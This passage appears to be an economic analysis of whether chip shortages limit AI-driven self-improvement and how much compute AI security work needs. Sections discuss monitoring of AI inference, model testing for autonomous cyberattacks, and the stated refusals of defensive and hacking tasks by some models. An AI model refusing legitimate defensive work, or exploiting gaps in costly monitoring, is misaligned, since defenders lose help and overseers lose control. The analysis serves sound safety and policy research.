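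Another weakness of the baseline estimate is that, while compute was getting cheaper, companies bought more of it partly because larger models turned out to work better and investors were willing to pay for them. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for such influences by using local wage levels, and the estimate barely changed, at 2.77. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89. A value below 1 implies a ceiling on output, although with equal weights the ceiling is more than 300 times the starting level.

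Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 decides if progress can keep accelerating. In Whitfill and Wu's model,

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = θ × A^(φ − 1) × (research output)^λ

where A is the current efficiency of algorithms and θ is a constant. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while φ is below 1 if improvements get harder to find. If φ is 0.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate for the same research output.

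If AI does the research and the number of chips is fixed, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If σ is above 1, research output keeps rising with the number of researchers, and growth accelerates if φ + λ is above 1. If σ is below 1, research output approaches its ceiling, improvements get harder to find, and growth slows. Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion fairly implausible in that case, because it would require improvements to get easier to find over time.

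### Davidson's case that the bottleneck is weak

Epoch AI argued that a software intelligence explosion could end early, based on an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. He calculated that this elasticity would limit AI software progress to about six times its current pace, however many AI researchers there were. Elasticity estimates from other parts of the economy give limits between about 2 and 100 times the current pace.

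Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas AI could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And elasticities tend to be higher in the long run, because firms find new ways to organise production around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers might make these adjustments in weeks, while human organisations take years.

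The first point makes Davidson's estimate uncertain too, because nobody has observed research with thousands of times more labour per chip. A training run that needs three months on the available chips also still takes three months, however fast the researchers think, and those whose work depends on its results have to wait.

Davidson's more specific arguments concern what AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. First, they could run smaller experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train twice as many models of a given quality on the same chips, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't.

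One objection is that larger models need larger experiments. As algorithms improve, developers also train better models, so the number of near-frontier experiments they can run stays the same. Small tests can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so a small test alone would have badly underestimated it. But that test would still have shown that the Transformer was better, and tests at several sizes would have revealed the trend. Davidson expects AI researchers to get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would raise *x* in Whitfill and Wu's formula.

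He also replies that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

That reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed about 90 runs of that size in a year, and the fleet has grown much larger since. The number of near-frontier experiments Anthropic could run has therefore probably risen, in a year when its progress also sped up. In the earlier period, leading developers were taking a growing share of the world's compute, so the world total isn't the right comparison for that period either.

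AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early, but the gain from this has a limit. If one idea in ten works, researchers who could always tell which one would get ten times as many successes from the same chips. Any further gain would have to come from better ideas or tests that use less compute. Perfect judgement is also unlikely, because improvements interact. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues combined saved far less compute together than their separate results implied, and researchers would have had trouble predicting that without running the experiment.

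Davidson's third suggestion is to look for routes to progress that avoid large experiments. Developers can improve the software that lets a model use tools and check its own work, or have models generate training data for their successors. He argues that only one such route has to succeed, so the bottleneck holds only if all of them need a lot of compute. Many do. Testing new software around a model means running the model on thousands of tasks, and generating training data requires large-scale inference, so these routes reduce the need for training runs more than the need for chips.

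Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings hard to believe. If a developer had trillions of brilliant AI researchers and only today's chips, he thinks it would progress more than ten times as fast as now, and probably more than 30 times. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher were as good as the company's best. The median answer was sixfold. That suggests talent is scarce even when the amount of compute is fixed, but the evidence is only eight people's guesses about something none of them has seen. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could maintain that the ceiling is low.

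Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case chips would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. That is about three and a half years of progress if effective compute normally grows 24-fold a year. A few months later, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden gave a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These later estimates are of an explosion's size once AI has automated the research, whereas the 10% to 40% is the chance that one happens at all.

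### AI researchers need chips too

The examples so far leave out the chips needed to run the AI systems doing the research. A developer could use those chips for experiments instead, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats compute for running these systems and compute for experiments as separate inputs, either of which can run short.

Suppose a developer's research chips could run 100 times as much research labour as it has now, if it used them for nothing else. It gives a share *s* of the chips to AI researchers and the rest to experiments, so that L = 100*s* and K = 1 − *s*. With an elasticity of 0.5, the best share is one chip in eleven. Labour then rises ninefold, experiments shrink by 9%, and

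output = 1 ÷ (0.5/0.91 + 0.5/9.1) = 1.65

With free labour it would have been 1.98. The result for other elasticities is quite different:

| Elasticity | Output if AI labour is free | Best share of chips for AI researchers | Output if AI labour needs chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 9% | 1.65 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 99% | 25 |

In every row, doubling the developer's chips doubles its output, because it can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. With a fixed human staff, doubling the chips would raise output by only 33% to 46%. Automated research could therefore be much faster than human research and still be slowed more by a shortage of chips. Better algorithms would ease the shortage by letting each chip run more AI researchers, but the developer would have to find those algorithms first.

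AI labour probably uses a small part of OpenAI's compute so far. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If OpenAI has 3,000 researchers who use an average of $5,000 a day, and supplying that AI costs the company half of what customers pay, the total would be about $2.7 billion a year. That is roughly 5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

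The share could rise quickly. In mid-August the median researcher was using just over $600 a day, and by the November report that figure had roughly quadrupled. Two more increases of that size, with the same staff and compute budget, would take AI researchers from 5% of OpenAI's compute to almost 90%. OpenAI would have to ration its staff's use long before then. Part of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models. Token counts, which are a better measure of how much work the models do, have also grown rapidly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

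### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. OpenAI put the March figure at 23%. Success varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI's September report found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

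These figures measure how much research labour AI can supply, not how much it speeds up research. OpenAI's number of experiments per active researcher, which reached a record in August 2026, is somewhat better evidence of a speedup. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal since 2025, and more chips would have allowed more experiments even without the agents.

Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reached the more cautious conclusion that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google attributed the model's unusually high score to more compute and investment in its organisation.

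However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements may be accurate if the help became important only in the autumn, or if it brought releases forward without changing the longer trend. The safety report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it assessed the whole research process. An executive promoting new models has reason to emphasise a success.

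The companies also differ in how much they use AI. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI speeds up engineering most at Anthropic, somewhat less at OpenAI and much less at Google DeepMind, whose models are worse at coding and research. If so, Google's result is weak evidence of what happens when AI labour is plentiful, because Google didn't yet have much of it.

AI research could also fail to speed up for reasons unrelated to chips. Suppose agents do half of a project's work ten times as fast and people still do the other half at the old speed. The project then takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this second bottleneck, in which tasks that only people can do delay the rest. By design, it leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it can't show which bottleneck would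 come first.

To measure how easily labour can replace chips, researchers would need to vary labour while keeping the number of chips fixed. Small changes would reveal little. With equal weights on labour and chips, doubling labour raises output by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and no current measure of research output is precise enough to tell these apart. The gap becomes obvious when labour rises a hundredfold, but no developer has reported an increase close to that. A company could learn more by giving some teams many more agents than others but the same number of chips. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised experiments of this kind.

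Capability scores for publicly released models don't yet show a clear speed-up. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have improved at a nearly constant rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and tentatively attributed most of the increase to AI. If that is right, automated research can already make up for a sizeable slowdown in compute. A company that doubles its pace and then loses 30% of it to a chip shortage is still 40% faster than before. Premise 4 would then be wrong as a claim about the overall pace of progress, though Anthropic would still progress faster with more chips.

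### Faster chip design and a slow feedback

AI might also relieve the shortage by improving the chips. In November OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for inference, and in hardware from AMD. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a gain of up to 14% for AMD's next flagship GPU on a combined measure of power use, performance and area. The work reportedly fitted about a year of development into less than five months.

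A 14% gain in a chip design would add much less than 14% to the world's stock of compute. Suppose, generously, that every AI chip sold in a year did 14% more work for the same wafers, memory and packaging. New chips will make up about 62% of the stock at the end of 2026, so the gain would enlarge the stock by almost 9%, or about one month of growth at the current rate. AMD sells only a small share of the world's AI chips, so the real effect of its gain would be even smaller.

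The gain also takes a long time to arrive, since companies settle most designs at least a year before production and the chips then have to be made, packaged and installed. Software improvements reach users much sooner because they work on chips that are already running. Whitfill and Wu note that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1%. A developer gets even a small gain like this on all its chips as soon as it changes the code.

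Shorter design times could help more than better circuits if they let companies adapt to shortages. AI chips were crowding into TSMC's 3 nm lines in 2026 because designers had committed to that node years earlier. A company that could redesign a chip in a few months might move it to a less crowded node, or change it to use less memory. The foundry would still have to test and qualify the new version, and TSMC has few idle lines.

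In manufacturing, AI could raise output soonest by improving yields, since discarding fewer chips requires no new buildings or machines. Speeding up fab construction, which takes years, or ASML's production of lithography machines would be much harder. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes improvements in AI software from improvements in chip technology and in the whole chain of chip production. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect progress through hardware to start more gradually than progress through software, though it could eventually become very fast. AI's help with chip design and manufacturing is unlikely to ease the chip shortage much before the fabs now under construction open in 2027 and 2028.

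## How much compute security work needs and when it competes with training

Security teams want some of the same scarce chips as AI researchers, and how many they need depends on the work. Finding and repairing software flaws takes a burst of computing each time someone scans the code. Detecting attacks takes computing every day, because one could come at any time. AI developers also test their models for dangerous abilities before release and monitor them afterwards, and monitoring takes more computing with every request the models handle.

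### Finding and repairing software flaws

Some of the best public data on cost come from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams built systems that find and patch flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code. Some older reports give 77% and 61%, because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws.

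DARPA puts the average cost in its AIxCC competition at about $152 a task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, gives this as the cost of one successful step, such as proving that a flaw exists or patching it, not the cost of the whole process. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, $82,000 of it on AI models and the rest on other computing. That is about $6,600 for each planted flaw they found, and about the same for each million lines of code.

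Suppose the world's important open-source software comes to 10 billion lines and the cost rises in proportion to the number of lines. Private AI spending in 2026 is about $690 billion.

| Scanning 10 billion lines | Yearly cost | Share of private AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year, at the cost of DARPA's final | $66 million | 0.01% |
| Every month, at the same cost | $800 million | 0.1% |
| Once a year, spending 100 times as much per line | $6.6 billion | 1% |
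| Every month, spending 100 times as much per line | $80 billion | 12% |

Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) equates $10,000 with roughly 2,500 hours on an H100, or $4 an hour. At that rate, $66 million would rent fewer than 2,000 H100s for a year, compared with a world stock of roughly 53 million H100-equivalents. The actual number would be lower, because less than a quarter of the money in DARPA's final went on AI models.

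The more expensive rows allow for flaws that are harder to find than planted ones. Those costs are not far-fetched, since an engineer writing for SemiAnalysis spent more than $10,000 in a few hours on a large group of AI agents that read through code. But only the last row would take a noticeable share of the world's AI chips, and rescanning everything each month is unnecessary when most code hasn't changed.

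A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws that scans might miss. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented such proofs, made with a company called Theorem, for 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had automated tests that run a program on many inputs to check for crashes. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements that no input could cause a crash, then proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.

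The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

We can roughly estimate the cost from the proofs' length. Suppose each line takes 15 tokens and Claude wrote ten lines for every one it kept. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives a price of $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5. At that price, the proofs would cost $540,000, or about $4,400 a library. The real cost could easily be several times higher or lower. For comparison, people took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a single operating system.

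The proofs apply only to the code that the tests reach, running on a simplified model of a computer, and they don't show that a program does what its designers intended. For example, a banking program could let one customer read another's statements without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such errors, and the simplest worked best.

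### Detecting attacks

Companies keep records of activity on their networks, and analysts investigate anything suspicious. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested AI agents on this work with 31 questions from a public training exercise about two simulated break-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. Answering every question three times cost $28.80, so investigating each break-in once cost about $5, not counting the record-keeping software or analysts' time.

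If 100,000 organisations each ran 20 such investigations a day, they would spend about $3.7 billion a year. That is around 0.5% of private AI spending, but more than 50 times the cost of scanning all the code in the table's first row once a year.

Kassianik and colleagues also asked whether a bigger budget helps defenders as much as attackers. They compared the same models on 39 hacking challenges, and calculated how each would have scored if it had to stop after spending $0.80 on a question instead of $2.10:

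| Model | Attack score, $0.80 to $2.10 | Failures removed | Defence score, $0.80 to $2.10 | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 42% | 91.3% to 93.9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 43% | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 30% | 74.1% to 81.0% | 27% |

The columns for failures removed show how much of the gap to a perfect score the extra money closed. DeepSeek's model is the clearest case of extra money helping attack but not defence. Doubling its defensive budget to $4.20 in a separate run raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, too little to distinguish from chance. Kassianik and colleagues observed that extra money often paid for more searches after an agent had already missed the important clue.

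The other two models fit that conclusion less well. Opus had little room to improve on defence, and GPT-5.5 gained about equally on attack and defence once we allow for its higher starting score on attack. The defensive exercise is also old and public, and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% without seeing any of the network records, which suggests that some of the answers were in its training data.

Older evidence suggests the opposite. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a different set of investigations and found that its average score rose from about 0.29 to 0.62 when the best of ten attempts counted, though each further attempt helped less. But picking the best attempt requires an answer key, which an analyst doesn't have during a real investigation.

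The main reason compute helps attackers more than defenders may be that an attacker knows when an attack has worked, so a model can try many times and keep the attempt that succeeds. An investigator who gets ten different explanations of a suspicious login still has to work out which is right. Crashes are also easy to recognise, so extra compute should help defenders more in searching for crashes than in investigations.

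### Testing and monitoring AI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to see whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone. The exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed AISI's second exercise, a simulated power plant, in 3 of 10 attempts.

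The simulated networks have no defenders, and the models face no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network once it has access, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

These tests cost much less than people first thought. Drew Breunig, a technology writer, estimated in April that each Mythos Preview attempt cost $12,500. Crosley (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that Breunig had priced all 100 million tokens as output, the most expensive kind. In July AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for the downloadable model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of those models finished the exercise. Crosley estimates that a Mythos Preview run cost a few hundred dollars, since its tokens cost five times as much as those of Opus.

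The bill is so much lower because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and developers charge very little for text the model has already processed. At the prices Franzen reports for Opus 5.5, 100 million tokens would cost $59 if 95 million were reread text at $0.20 per million, 4 million were new text stored at $5 per million, and 1 million were output at $20 per million. If all 100 million were output, they would cost $2,000.

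Thorough testing costs more than a single run suggests. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 50% to 80% takes six doublings, which raises the cost of an $85 test to $5,440. Testers who stop early will underestimate a model's abilities. About 8% of the tasks in one of AISI's test suites could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more. On the simulated networks, AISI saw gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

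Testing is a small expense for a large developer. Anthropic checked Opus 5.5's behaviour in roughly 2,000 scenarios before release. If each scenario cost $85, the same as one of AISI's runs, the audit would cost about $170,000, compared with a compute bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter. The $85 figure is probably far too high.

Monitoring is the expensive part of security work. Suppose OpenAI spends half of its planned $50 billion compute budget for 2026 on inference and monitors all of that inference, which the company estimates would take 20% extra compute. Monitoring would then cost $5 billion a year, or 10% of the company's compute budget. That is about 75 times the cost of scanning 10 billion lines of code once, and it covers only one company.

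### Whether security becomes a contest in token spending

Breunig argued from AISI's April results that if the best models keep finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, a defender has to spend more on finding them than attackers will. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) brought the argument to a wide audience of programmers. Its title compares security to Bitcoin mining, where the participants who do the most computing win the most coins. If Breunig is right, demand for defensive compute has no natural limit, because each side has to respond to the other's spending.

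How much compute security work needs depends on how quickly the flaws run out. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each $10,000 of searching finds half of those that remain. After spending $70,000, the defender has probably found all but one, and an attacker with $1 million will find little that is new. Suppose instead that a $1,000 search finds 20 flaws and every tenfold increase in spending finds 20 more. A defender who spends $100,000 finds 60, but an attacker who spends $1 million finds those 60 and another 20 that the defender has not fixed. Both sides have reason to keep outspending each other only in the second case.

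AISI's results look more like the second case, but they measure how far an attack gets through a fixed network, not how many flaws remain in a program. Proofs like those of Anthropic and Theorem can rule out one kind of flaw in one piece of code, however much an attacker spends. But programmers keep adding new code, and better models find flaws that earlier searches missed. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source code that had already been through decades of expert review and millions of hours of automated testing.

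Breunig recognised that diminishing returns would end the race between attackers and defenders. He thought falling token prices would not end it, because they help both sides. He also thought attackers would spend up to what a successful attack is worth.

Willison argued in favour of open-source software that defenders can share the cost of securing it. If 10,000 companies use a library, a $100,000 scan costs them $10 each and protects them all. Breunig agreed but added that a popular library also attracts more attackers, since one flaw gives them access to all of its users.

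Sharing works only if those users install the fixes. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Crosley describes an experiment in which an Anthropic researcher used a small downloadable model to turn the public details of a browser fix into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. A company that takes a month to update gets little protection from the scanning others have paid for.

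Defenders also know their own systems better than attackers do, because they have the source code, the design documents and a safe copy to experiment on. When AISI tested a copy of its own research platform, a model found a serious chain of weaknesses for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers have the source code too. It is shrinking for other software as models get good at working out what a compiled program does. GPT-5.5 solved one puzzle of this kind in under 11 minutes for $1.73, while a human expert needed about 12 hours.

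Defenders can often manage with cheaper models or older methods. The SemiAnalysis engineer also had AI write a program that tests software automatically, which cost on the order of $1,000 for a few days' work. It found more serious bugs, on average, than the agents that cost over $10,000. FuzzingBrain, an automated system, found 62 new flaws in 26 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 36 by the time its developers published the results. But a cheap search can miss a lot. When the security company Snyk gave Claude Opus 4.7 a simple request to look for flaws, at $0.92 to $1.52 per project, the model found one of four known flaws.

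Attackers can use cheap models as well. UK AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still rated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, well below the newest leading models. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step exercise once in ten attempts.

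The strongest reason to doubt that tokens will decide the contest is the shortage of people to deal with what the models find. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects, as of 22 May 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by Mythos Preview | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
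| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixed in the official version | 97 |

Reviewers had looked at only 8% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had fixed 6% of those reported to them. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because Anthropic had announced the model only six weeks earlier and repairs take time. Still, checking the remaining 21,119 possible flaws would take about 42 person-years if an expert needs four hours for each, so more compute for searching would only have made the queue longer.

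Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), about a project that uses OpenAI's Codex to help open-source maintainers, agrees that finding bugs is now the easy part. AI can help with the rest, and the systems in DARPA's final wrote most of their patches in well under a day. But maintainers are responsible for what goes into their software and have to be sure a patch doesn't break something else. In November, Anthropic (2026) was still relying on outside firms to check its findings and contact maintainers.

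### When defence displaces training

An hour of chip time spent on defence takes an hour from training only if both need the same chips, no chips are idle and the developer can't get more. Even then, managers might take the hour from serving customers instead. A developer that divides chip time so that the last hour is equally valuable in every use would take a little from both.

Many security jobs don't compete with training for chips. Automated software tests run mostly on ordinary processors. AI agents that read code can run on chips too scattered for a large training run, or at night, when customers need fewer chips. A model evaluation can usually wait a few hours. But monitoring has to keep up with the models being monitored, so it needs the most chips when customers do.

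Suppose a developer has 60,000 chips for research and 40,000 for inference, and decides to monitor all of its inference. If monitoring takes 20% extra compute, it needs another 8,000 chips. Taking them from research shrinks research by 13%. If the developer instead fits monitoring within its inference chips, only 33,300 of them can serve customers, and it serves 17% fewer requests. If it can rent another 8,000 chips at $2 an hour, it pays $140 million a year and cuts nothing. When chips are too scarce to rent, the safety team has to compete with other teams for the chips the developer already has.

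More chips wouldn't end the competition for compute between security work and training. If a developer doubles its inference, monitoring doubles too and still takes the same fraction of the total. Better monitoring methods would help more. For instance, a model that uses little compute could check every request and pass only the suspicious ones to a model that uses more.

Some security measures, such as Anthropic's six-week training delay and OpenAI's August rules, slow training without using any chips, and they free up chips for other work.

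OpenAI's best-known attempt to protect safety research from competition with training for compute failed. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, which would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

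The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it was also smaller than it sounded. OpenAI was running about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024. A fifth of that is about 21,000, which would have been 1.2% of the company's fleet two years later. The figure may be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI set no public timetable and published no record of how it used its compute, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was keeping the promise. A useful pledge would state a share of current compute, updated every year, and let an auditor check it.

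### Defenders who can't pay

In a shortage, chips go to whoever will pay the most for them, and the defenders with the most useful work to do may have very little money. Suppose a scan costs $10,000 and would prevent $1 million of losses, spread evenly over a library's 10,000 users. Each user would gain $100, so no single user will pay for the scan. The volunteer who maintains the library gains almost nothing and can't afford it either. But an AI company will pay $10,000 for chip time that earns it $11,000.

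This would happen even if chips were plentiful, but scarcity makes it worse by raising prices and encouraging developers to limit use. A volunteer is likely to use a monthly subscription, and developers short of compute tighten subscription limits first. The SemiAnalysis engineer used about twice the weekly allowance of a $200-a-month account to write two testing programs. That is a minor expense for a paid engineer, but it might end a volunteer's project.

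AI companies usually support security work with usage credits, which let people use their models for free. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits to the finalists in DARPA's competition, for a total of $1.05 million. The teams used $82,000 worth of model time in the final. They also needed credits to develop their systems, but a lack of money for models doesn't seem to have held them back.

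A much larger programme, Project Glasswing, accompanied Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through it, Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and open-source organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Crosley cites Anthropic's claim that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became public. Maintainers had fixed few of the reported flaws by late May, so a larger share in cash might have done more good, since maintainers can't pay reviewers with usage credits.

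Anthropic said it restricted the release to give defenders time to repair their software before others had a model that could attack it. A shortage of compute may also have been a reason. The model cost five times as much per token as Opus, and Anthropic had begun limiting customers' use at peak hours the month before. But if a lack of chips had been the only problem, Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone willing to pay a high enough price. Instead, it chose users by what they would do with the model, so security was probably the main reason, and the shortage made the decision less costly.

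Safety restrictions can also prevent defenders from using AI models. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, refused all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges in Kassianik and colleagues' study, and refused at some point in 5 of 93 defensive attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the hacking challenges at first and 87.2% after the researchers verified their identity with OpenAI, though other things may have changed between the two runs. A defender checking whether a flaw is real could face such refusals regardless of how many chips are available.

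Public computing could help people whom companies have no reason to support. The main American programme, the National AI Research Resource, gives academic researchers access to AI computing. It receives about $30 million in public funding, enough to rent about 860 H100s for a year at $4 an hour each. Private AI spending is 23,000 times as large, though this somewhat overstates the gap, because most of that money pays for serving customers and companies also donate computing to the programme.

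Whether $30 million is enough depends on the work. At DARPA's $152 a task, it would pay for nearly 200,000 successful steps in finding and patching flaws, far more than maintainers could handle. It would pay for little research on how large models behave as they learn. A single training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million, so the whole budget would cover 13% of one. Outsiders doing that kind of research depend on the AI companies for access.

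### Whether slower chip growth helps defenders

If chip supply slows AI progress, models with new attack abilities arrive later and defenders have longer to prepare. The 2026 shortage probably delayed new capabilities by between two weeks and three months. The delay is useful when maintainers are working through a backlog of known flaws, because they need time more than chips.

Downloadable models match the best closed ones after four to seven months, and defenders with early access to the closed models can use that time to repair their systems. If a lasting slowdown in chip supply made all progress 30% slower, they would have six to ten months. Defenders would gain less time if the makers of downloadable models could catch up by training on the closed models' outputs.

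But slower growth doesn't affect models that already exist. At $4 an hour, an $85 run is about 21 hours on one H100, so a shortage won't stop a determined attacker. It is more likely to stop a defender, who has to search all the code for every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. The extra time also helps only defenders who use it, and a hospital running software that nobody has updated for years will be no safer in six months.

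On balance, slower chip growth probably helps defenders a little, as long as someone pays for compute for those who can't afford it. Governments or AI companies could do that cheaply. Scanning 10 billion lines of code once a year takes about 2,000 H100s, less than a 20,000th of the world's stock, and reserving them would have no measurable effect on training. Reserving chips for developers' own monitoring is much harder, because it could take a tenth of a company's compute, which would otherwise go to research or sales. A developer that expects its rivals to skimp on monitoring will be tempted to do the same, especially when chips are scarce.
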